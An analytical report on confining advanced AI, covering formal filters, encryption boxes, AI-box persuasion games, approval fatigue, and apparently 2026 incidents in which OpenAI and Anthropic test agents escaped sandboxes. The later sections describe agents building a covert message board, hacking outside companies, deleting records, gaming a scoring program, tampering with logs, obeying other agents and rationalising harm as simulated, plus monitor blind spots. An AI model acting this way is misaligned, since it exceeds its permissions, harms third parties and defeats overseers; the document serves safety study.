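A developer can avoid undecidability by using a filter that refuses whatever it cannot verify. Suppose a computer controls a safe, and the only harmful thing a program can do is carry out the instruction OPEN. The filter admits a program only if OPEN appears nowhere in its text. This check takes a moment and never admits a harmful program, but it makes mistakes in the other direction:

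| Program | Is it harmless? | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2 and 2 and print the answer | Yes | Admit |
| Sort a list of names | Yes | Admit |
| OPEN | No | Refuse |
| If 2 + 2 = 5, OPEN | Yes | Refuse |
| Count upwards from 1; if the count becomes negative, OPEN | Yes | Refuse |
| Search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture; if one turns up, OPEN | Nobody knows | Refuse |

The filter refuses two of the four programs that are known to be harmless. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the last program is harmless too, and the filter refuses three out of five. A better filter could do the sum in the fourth program and admit it. With a rule that counting upwards from 1 never gives a negative number, it could also admit the fifth. To admit the last one, it would need a proof of Goldbach's conjecture.

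Improvements of this kind can make a filter refuse fewer harmless programs, but it will always refuse some. Pérez-Acle describes a program that, in effect, runs the filter on its own code, opens the safe if the filter admits it and otherwise does nothing. A filter that never admits a harmful program has to refuse this one, which then does nothing and is therefore harmless. Such a program exists for every reliable filter and is only slightly longer than the filter.

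Pérez-Acle also measured how many safe machines simple filters reject, using every possible machine of a basic type. A filter that checked only for the forbidden operation admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47.3% of those with five. For a similar filter against revealing a secret, the share fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. These machines were small enough to check exactly, so the crude filters caused the rejections, not undecidability. More careful methods certified 98.2% of 483,641 short programs for safety without a mistake.

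Engineers already accept this trade-off. The Linux operating system lets users add certain small programs to its core, but only if a built-in verifier can prove them safe. Programmers sometimes have to rewrite a harmless program until the verifier accepts it.

A superintelligence might lose much more of its value under such a filter. Alfonseca and colleagues say that formal verification works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change cannot be so restricted. They may be right, but this is a judgement about usefulness that doesn't follow from their theorem. The filter only has to admit enough useful programs to make the system worth building.

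### Finite computers

Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with m bits of memory can be in only 2ᵐ different states. If it runs for more steps than that without new input, it must return to an earlier state and then repeat itself for ever. A checker could therefore run any program for 2ᵐ steps and see everything it would ever do. But a phone has billions of bits, and even 2³⁰⁰ is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so this check is impractical.

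Time limits are more practical. If every program has to stop within an hour, a checker can run each one in isolation for that long and see whether it does anything forbidden. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. A program could use the hour to work out what a faster checker would conclude about it, and then do the opposite.

Running a program in isolation requires a working sandbox, so this method relies on containment instead of replacing it. The sandbox would also have to imitate everything in the outside world that might affect the program's behaviour. That is feasible for a program that sorts names but much harder for an AI that deals with people.

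### Systems built to be checked

Yampolskiy concedes that developers can design an AI with the safety properties they want, so they don't have to deal with an arbitrary one, as they would if aliens had sent it. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who puts the chances of controlling a superintelligence from outer space at "roughly zero" but says that fortunately this isn't the task.

Yampolskiy doubts that this will help in practice. He notes that a leading machine-learning conference may attract more than 10,000 people, while its safety workshop attracts about 100. He calculates that even if safety researchers are ten times as productive as their colleagues, they have at most about a 9% chance of creating the first general AI. He concludes that there is a 91% chance people will have to deal with an arbitrary one.

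Attendance at a workshop is a poor guide to how companies will design their systems. Even developers with little interest in safety choose their system's code and what it can reach, so the system isn't arbitrary in the mathematical sense. The worry makes more sense if it is about understanding AI systems. Fox suggests that if they keep getting harder to interpret as they improve, future ones may as well have come from outer space.

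Melo and colleagues propose building AI so that people can check it. They would start with a small set of parts that they have proved to have some desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it, so every resulting system has the property too. They apply the idea to halting. A layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations such as addition and multiplication, so a network with a finite number of layers always halts.

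If such a network takes inputs of L bits, a checker could try all 2ᴸ of them and inspect each output. This makes alignment decidable, but even 100 bits would give about 10³⁰ inputs. Melo and colleagues suggest an arrangement that needs less computation, in which a second program checks each output as it appears and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless dummy. AI agents add a difficulty because they run a model in a loop that might never end. A counter that stops the loop after a set number of steps solves this.

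Melo and colleagues say that halting makes alignment possible to check but doesn't produce it. A program guaranteed to stop within an hour can still do a lot of harm in that hour. The scheme also depends on the judging program, and they acknowledge that defining it is the main difficulty in practice. Building a judge that could recognise every harmful output would already solve much of the control problem. The scheme could work well for outputs with a precise standard, such as a dose that must stay below a fixed limit.

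Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that checking a finite system that halts covers only that system, and an AI that rewrites its own code may become a different one. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether a safety property will still hold after the next change, and concludes that only systems that have stopped changing their behaviour can keep a permanent certificate.

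This theorem, too, is about all systems at once, so a cautious filter is again a possible answer. Developers could prevent the AI from changing itself, or accept only changes that come with a proof of safety, but they would then reject some harmless improvements.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Engineers can also restrict where a program's information goes without predicting what the program will do. Lampson aimed for this in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), where a confined program can pass information only to its caller. He had in mind a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and doesn't want the data sent to the program's owner.

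The simplest solution is to stop the confined program from calling any other program, but this rules out a lot of useful work. Lampson therefore considered letting it call programs that the customer trusts, and others if they are confined too. Nobody has to know whether a program will halt or do harm to apply these rules, so the halting problem is no obstacle. The engineering difficulty is finding every route by which information could get out.

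Lampson's definition doesn't limit what the program can tell its caller, which makes sense when the caller owns the data. But Chalmers worried about this channel in the case of a boxed AI, so developers also have to limit what the AI can tell its users.

### Counting what answers can carry

Developers can calculate this limit exactly. One yes-or-no answer can carry either of two messages, and each further answer doubles the number of possible messages. Twenty answers can carry any one of 1,048,576 messages. That is slightly more information than four letters of the alphabet can carry, since there are 456,976 ways to choose four letters.

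So little information can still be valuable. A chemist with a numbered list of about a million compounds could use 20 answers to learn which one the AI considers the best drug. The AI cannot add a compound of its own, so if every listed compound is safe to test, the chemist doesn't have to trust the AI's motives, because the worst it can do is waste the chemist's time. But the chemist has to think of the right compounds beforehand, which is the kind of work people would want a superintelligence to do.

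People can also use the count to work out how much they would have to check. One answer has two possible outcomes, and they can examine both before asking the question. Twenty answers have more than a million possible outcomes, and examining each for one minute would take about two years without a break. An AI that writes a page of text has far more possible outputs than anyone could examine.

The number of messages doesn't measure how much damage they can do. If a government asks whether an incoming missile is real, a false "yes" could start a war, even though the answer is only one bit. The limit also holds only if no information gets out except through the answers, which is Lampson's problem again. Restricting answers helps most when people have made sure they could accept the consequences of any answer the system might give.

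### The encrypted box

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a more elaborate kind of confinement in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010). It relies on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. In a toy example, a person who wants help adding 7 and 5 without revealing them adds 100 to the 7 and 200 to the 5, then gives a helper 107 and 205. The helper returns 312, and the person subtracts 300 to get 12. The helper has done the addition without learning the original numbers or the answer. Fully homomorphic encryption, which Craig Gentry first achieved in 2009, works for both addition and multiplication, and a computer can build any calculation of a fixed length from these two operations.

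In Christiano's proposal, an encrypted AI would run on a computer that doesn't have the key. The computer performs the same sequence of operations whatever the AI is calculating, so the AI's decisions cannot affect what the computer does. The only output is encrypted data, which is meaningless until someone with the key decrypts it. The developers have to decide in advance how long to run the calculation, because the computer cannot detect whether the AI has finished.

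The box is only as secure as its encryption. *What AI Cannot Solve* points out that theorems about undecidable problems don't prove that any particular encryption scheme is secure. Encryption also hides the AI's reasoning from its developers, who must use the key to check it for signs of deception.

The main practical obstacle is the amount of computing required. Homomorphic encryption typically makes a calculation on ordinary processors about a thousand to a million times slower, depending on the scheme and the task. An hour's work would take about six weeks at the low end and about 114 years at the high end. Engineers are designing special chips to reduce the slowdown, but large AI models need huge amounts of computing power even without encryption.

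Even an unbreakable version that needed little computing power would protect people only until somebody decrypted the output. Christiano imagined that researchers would already have an automatic test for an AI that reliably acts in people's interests. The box would hold a dangerous system until it had turned itself into one that passed. By Rice's theorem, a test that never passed a dangerous system would have to reject some safe ones. Without such a test, the encrypted box is useful for outputs that a simple program can check, such as mathematical proofs. If the output is advice, a person still has to read it and decide whether to follow it.

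## Tests of people as gatekeepers

Chalmers argued that a sealed system is useful only if something gets out of it. In many designs, a person decides what gets out, so the system is only as secure as that gatekeeper, however good the hardware and software are. Since 2002, people have tested gatekeepers with a role-playing game.

### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky devised the game for people who said they could keep an AI in a sealed computer and refuse to release it. One player acts as the AI and the other as the gatekeeper. They talk by text for at least two hours, and if the gatekeeper hasn't released the AI by the end, the AI player pays the gatekeeper a small sum. When Yudkowsky played the AI, Nathan Russell released him in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean released him in July 2002, with $20 at stake.

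He wrote down fuller rules after the second game. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may resist in any way, including by ignoring arguments or dropping out of character. The AI player may lie but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and willingly, so the AI player doesn't win by tricking the gatekeeper into a release or by getting them to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. Other rules help the AI player. For example, if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it is handing one over, and within the game the cure exists.

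People later offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. By his own account, he played three more games, won the first, lost the other two, and stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. That brought his total to three wins in five games. Even if his opponents had been a random sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, because five games are so few.

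Other players have had mixed results. Bloom and Multicore report that Justin Corwin played the AI 26 times and often but not always won. Corwin set no time limit and approached his opponents himself, whereas Yudkowsky's opponents had approached him. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage describes winning once as the AI and once as the gatekeeper in 2013. Tuxedage won only one of four games as the AI, losing once before that win and twice after it, for higher stakes. The gatekeeper who released Tuxedage decided on reflection that this had been the wrong choice, but with a real AI it would have been too late to reverse it.

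In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch (2024) describes being certain of winning, then giving in after about four hours. The players were housemates and had no money at stake.

### What the games can show

Yudkowsky wanted the games to test the claim that no words could ever persuade a determined person to open the box. A single honest win refutes that claim. The results are much less useful for estimating how often real guards would fail, and he calls them "strictly anecdotal evidence".

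Neither player may reveal what happened without the other's consent. Yudkowsky made this rule because people who read a transcript would say they wouldn't have fallen for that argument. But the rule also prevents anyone from checking why a gatekeeper gave in. A gatekeeper may have lost the argument, been tired, or wanted the public to take AI risk more seriously. An outsider read the logs of the game Tuxedage won as the AI and confirmed that the players had followed the rules, but this doesn't settle why the gatekeeper gave in. Datawitch defends the secrecy, saying that both players would have behaved differently if they had expected an audience.

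The players were also self-selected. Many came from a small online community that takes arguments about AI unusually seriously, and they may be easier to persuade with such arguments than a security guard. Games that the AI wins are probably also more likely to be reported. One reader of Datawitch's account had won as a gatekeeper but hadn't reported it because the result seemed predictable. The reader wondered how many others had done the same.

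Having a person play the AI makes the gatekeeper more likely to give in for one reason and less likely for another. The gatekeeper knows that the opponent is human and that saying yes will hurt nobody, so a defeat is weak evidence about a guard who believes that lives depend on refusing. But a superintelligence would be far more capable than any human player and might have months to talk to its guards, so a victory over a person is weak evidence that a guard could resist a superintelligence.

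### How well language models persuade

Controlled trials avoid some of these problems because researchers assign participants to conditions at random and test real AI models. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied 76,977 UK adults and 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, talked with a model for about nine minutes on average, and then rated the statements again. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the most advanced models moved opinions by roughly 9 to 12 points. A month after conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

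Larger models were more persuasive, but the gain was gradual. A tenfold increase in training computation was associated with about 1.6 extra points. There was no sign of a sudden leap in persuasive power, though none of the models was close to a superintelligence.

A guard has a reason to resist persuasion, which participants in an opinion survey usually lack. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, came closer to a guard's position by paying quiz takers for correct answers. Of their 1,242 participants, 354 acted as persuaders and earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. Other quiz takers talked with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. Quiz takers in both groups knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful. They chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the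 time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, they chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that newer models have kept this advantage. Its second study tested four of them without a human comparison group, because an earlier generation had already outperformed human persuaders.

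*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial closest to a gatekeeper's decision. In it, 120 people did four tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or deciding how much access a programming assistant should have to their files. In two of the tasks, the AI had a hidden goal that conflicted with the participant's interests. Participants made the choice that served this goal 65.4% of the time. Some would probably have made the same choice without any pressure, so persuasion doesn't account for the whole figure.

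All these trials put people into a conversation with a model that was trying to influence them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

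Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), which was barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The quiet persuasion shifted support for a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, and the open conversation shifted it by about 21. The quiet chatbot had few chances to raise the subject, and four in ten of its users never saw it mention a basic income. A gatekeeper doesn't have this protection, because talking with the AI is part of the job.

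### Changing an opinion and breaking a rule

A guard whose willingness to release an AI starts at 0 on a 100-point scale would still be unwilling after a ten-point shift. People in a trial also lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, whereas a guard who breaks a rule may lose a job and, with a dangerous AI, much more. A trained guard knows that the system may be hostile, has decided in advance what to refuse and can ask a colleague for help. A reader of Datawitch's account observed that prisoners are always trying to win over prison staff and almost always fail.

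*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) covered seven studies that measured persuasion in many ways, from attitude change to actual compliance. It warned that some of these measures may be further from real behaviour than others. Researchers have no standard way to convert one kind of result into another.

Other differences between a trial and a guard's job favour the AI. We can't tell from an average how easily the most persuadable people were swayed. In the trial by Liu and colleagues, some quiz takers followed Claude on one question in ten and others on every question. An AI that deals with many guards may need only one who follows it every time. A guard may also spend years with a system, rather than the trial's nine minutes. But more time doesn't always help the persuader. Claude's influence weakened as the quiz went on and people found it unreliable,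 while the human persuaders' influence did not.

### Approval fatigue

Guards can also fail without anyone trying to persuade them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew.

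This loss of attention is called approval fatigue. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who approves everything without looking will be right 999 times and will finish sooner than a careful colleague. People therefore learn from experience not to look. They can then approve a dangerous request even if the agent never argues for it and has no wish to escape, since the request may just be a mistake.

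Most permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97% and describes a better test. A research firm gave 1,053 paid testers programming work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped only 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check stopped 89% of the same commands.

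Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in how the comparison came out. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. But that was equally true at the start of a session, so it doesn't easily explain why they got worse as it went on.

Other research supports this. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the 80, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

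Even an attentive user can't judge a request that leaves out the important facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that those facts may lie outside the action, for example in the steps before it. The gatekeeper in an AI-box game has an easier task in this respect, because they have only one decision to make and know which one it is.

Building an AI doesn't depend on any one person's steadiness in this way. An engineer who loses concentration may waste a week of computing, but colleagues can find the mistake and run the training again, whereas a guard who approves the wrong request may be unable to correct the mistake. A company with thousands of excellent engineers can therefore build a very capable system whose containment still depends on whoever is answering the requests at the time.

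### Relying less on one guard

This weakness is specific to boxes that let one person decide whether to release the AI, and developers can build other kinds. Yudkowsky's rules give one gatekeeper sole power to release it, but he suggested that other people try a variant with a committee. If several people must agree to a release and each judges separately, one person's lapse isn't enough to free the AI.

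However, adding tired reviewers would help only slowly. At the 13.6% rate in Anthropic's study, two independent reviewers who could each stop a command would together stop about 25% of the dangerous ones. Matching the automated check would take about 15 reviewers. Real reviewers would probably do worse, because the same dull requests would bore all of them and each might count on the others to look.

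The extra guard can also be a machine. In the trial by Wachowiak and colleagues, a second AI model watched some participants' conversations and privately warned them of manipulation. This cut the hidden-goal model's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%, even though the second model was the weaker of the two. The warnings also made participants somewhat less likely to accept good advice from honest assistants.

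Fixed rules remove many of the decisions people would otherwise have to make. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that lets the agent change files in its own workspace but blocks the network unless the user allows it. The agent could then do most of its work without asking, and permission requests fell by 84%. A computer also enforces such limits equally strictly every time. The original version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had no component with the authority to grant an exception, so nobody could obtain one through a clever argument and a tired user could not approve one by mistake.

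People still have to write the rules. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that a sandbox helps only if someone has configured it correctly. A permission that made sense when a user granted it may not suit a later situation. Tired users also write loose rules. By June 2026, about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had given it standing permission to run some commands, and many of these permissions in effect covered any command. But engineers can write a rule once, when they are alert, and have others check it before anything depends on it.

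A system has less opportunity to argue if its reviewer sees only the actions it proposes and not its reasons. The AI-box games, by contrast, allow at least two hours of free conversation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that receives the user's instructions and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. In an early test, the check still missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, usually because it wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to.

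These measures leave people with fewer decisions, such as whether to give a system more access, and people may make those decisions more carefully. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval but 3% of its individual requests, although a plan also contains more to disagree with. A company could have several trained people spend days on a decision about access, which it could never do for every command. But a superintelligence would still have more reason to influence those people than anyone else, and nobody has tested trained guards against a system that capable.

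## What happened when AI companies confined their own models

The models that got out of AI companies' tests in 2026 reached the internet over networks they were already using. They didn't have to persuade anyone, unlike the confined system in the AI-box games, which gets out by persuading a guard to release it. In one case, the company took about seven months to find out.

### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

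OpenAI's sandboxes are virtual computers that carry out the actions a model chooses, such as editing a document or running a program, while limiting their effects elsewhere. In some tasks the company also cut off the internet, and in most settings it did not want the agents to contact one another. But the agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal service that supplied it and could fetch new packages from the internet.

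OpenAI dates the first unintended communication to May 12, 2026, when an agent in training left a note on the service asking other agents for a missing file. On May 26, an agent got the service to relay a request to the internet. Agents shared methods like this in more notes, and the service became a message board. In late May, a team inside OpenAI noticed some of the messages and some of the forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the next stage of the incident did not know about the message board.

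That stage began on July 4, when heavy traffic from the agents crashed the service. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, which erased the message board. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity tests, and by July 8 the agents had restored both the message board and their internet access.

The main test was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string of characters. Some agents that were stuck looked for answers elsewhere. Between July 10 and 12 they used leaked passwords and previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Other agents targeted OpenAI's own network and by July 19 had full administrator access to one of its research clusters.

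Hugging Face made the break-in public on July 16. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on July 19, which was 54 days after an agent first reached the internet. The company linked its own agents to the break-in the next day and disclosed this on July 21.

Most of what is known about these weeks comes from OpenAI. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, also investigated. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. That period includes the break-in but not the signs that OpenAI missed in May, so outsiders have not checked the part that reflects worst on the company's management.

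### Why the agents left the sandbox

OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to tasks the agents could not solve. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some tasks may have no known solution. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some took more risks the longer they reasoned.

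Training had also rewarded cheating. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt many tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. When the company reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model, it found more and more attempts to search for hidden files, inspect network settings and test the limits of the tools. Training reinforced this behaviour, and OpenAI thinks the model may have carried it over into the cybersecurity tests.

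*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood found. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board during the week under review. Within four hours they developed a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task, then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it. They also tried to tamper with logs. The agents were working against both the network barrier and Babcock and colleagues' requirement that a container keep the developers' observations accurate.

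The effort gained the agents nothing. Some had read ExploitGym's published code and inferred that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the answer, but OpenAI's version checked only the answer, which most of them already had.

The agents also took orders from one another. One recognised that it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission. Other agents read the message board, judged the break-in unethical and refused to take part. The break-in continued without them, because it did not need every agent.

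OpenAI had safeguards that might have prevented much of this, but it had not applied them to these internal tests. It wanted to measure what the models could do, so it ran them with fewer restrictions than the models it sells. In a later experiment, OpenAI gave a model the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, which could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

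That is a large reduction in how often a model tries to get out, but it doesn't show whether the sandbox holds when one does try. If 1,200 agents would otherwise misbehave, a 100-fold reduction still leaves 12, and the message board started with a note from a single agent. The ChatGPT setup would also defeat part of the purpose of the test, because developers can't find out the worst a model can do without letting it try.

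Monitoring doesn't have that drawback, since developers can watch a model without restraining it. OpenAI already used monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, on many training runs but not on these tests. The company calculates that the monitoring system it was using by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI had by then improved its monitors with hindsight, so this result probably overstates how well monitoring would have worked in July.

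### Anthropic's open door

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had also broken into real organisations' systems during tests. In September Anthropic added a fourth case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The incident dated from January 2026, but the company had missed it in its first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts. A second search covered about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

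The same outside partner built all four tests. Each gave Claude a fictional scenario, a target machine and a secret to retrieve. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. The models worked alone for 10 to 34 hours per run.

| Model | What it did | How it treated the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software library; 15 systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation |
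| Internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations | Decided that it was on a replica of the whole internet, then stopped when it realised that it was not |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
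| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside organisations' systems | Had been unable to abort its task |

In July, Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. By September, it instead thought the models had read the evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

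An experiment with Mythos 5 supports the new interpretation. Anthropic restarted the model at various points in the original run and changed the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by chance, because it usually kept going when Anthropic reran that part of its work.

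Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time. Nobody knows how often they would mistake the real internet for a simulation and do the same.

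Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. It may be right, since the models had no barrier to break through. But a network mistake doesn't as easily explain why the company didn't notice the open connection for months, or why its models kept attacking despite evidence that they were doing real damage. Keeping the tests offline would have contained these models, but it wouldn't have made them any safer to release.

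Anthropic found that its live monitors would have reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. But a newer monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Claude Code's automated check avoids this problem because it isn't given the agent's explanations, but it would have blocked only two of the first three incidents.

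In a separate case, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and that the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online. The testers could not have isolated the model better without changing the test, so their control depended on the model staying within its instructions.

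### What a better box costs

OpenAI responded by spending more on containment and slowing its research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. The reasons included the incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's safety framework.

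OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and flag anything suspicious for more thorough automated investigation. The company estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. A company with a fixed supply of computing power would have about 83% left for running the models. This looks like a medium burden in the classification by Babcock and colleagues.

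Rivals may not take on the same computing overhead. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that, days earlier, Anthropic had argued that its safeguards were good enough to continue without slowing down. A company that pauses alone risks falling behind, even if it can easily spare the computing power.

The August work did not prevent another escape. On September 20 an agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. The kill switch had failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training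 and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated.

Detection time had fallen from weeks to minutes since the summer. Stopping the model was now the slow part, and OpenAI built a central system to do it. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the system itself breaks down. It works on the servers that run the models, so it doesn't rely on each researcher to write a stop function into a program.

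The 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff had 30 minutes after the most serious alerts to establish that nothing was wrong. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity. Wiener's worry about speed applies mainly to this interval. A company can shorten it by letting software stop the job automatically, though this causes more false alarms. OpenAI now uses automatic stops in its research environment when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

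OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, shows at what stage the company thinks such restrictions can last. During research, when nobody is sure how a model will behave, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone. Once a model passes a safety review, employees can use it outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, along with filters and monitoring.

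Confinement is temporary even at OpenAI, which has just rebuilt its sandbox, much as *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* proposed in 2017. A model that never leaves the sandbox cannot do most of the work OpenAI wants from it. Safety then depends on whether the review before a model leaves can distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one, and Anthropic admits that its own tests before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as it found in Mythos 5.

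OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes what a stricter review might involve. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues, but acknowledges that it would be hard to make the arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. When LeCun compares AI with jet engines, he assumes a standard of engineering that OpenAI does not think it can meet yet.

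### The pace of building

While OpenAI was adding these safeguards, METR was studying whether AI was speeding up research at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). According to Lorica's summary of the 11-week study, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

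The estimate is uncertain. The pace was between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included models from other companies. The public version omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

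OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. A company that stopped completely for 25 days a year but otherwise progressed at twice its old pace would still make about 1.86 times its old annual progress. At 1.1 times the old pace, the pauses would cancel about three quarters of the gain. This comparison is rough, because it combines one company's pauses with another's speed and neither pause stopped all research. If METR's central estimate is right, pauses of this length lose less progress than AI assistance adds, and a developer could pause for considerably longer and still progress faster than before.

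Containment could benefit from the same assistance. OpenAI expects models to "soon drive most security work", including defence against other models, so that its safeguards improve as the models do. This is plausible for finding flaws, because a proposed attack either works or doesn't, which makes it the kind of well-defined task on which METR measured the acceleration. It is less clear that AI will help developers decide as quickly when to trust a containment system, because no single test can confirm that no serious flaws remain.

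Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report for METR. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed in October that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low. They thought this was mainly due to the models' limited capabilities, not the safeguards or the alignment training. The review was fairly light and based only on the company's report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but made no redactions.

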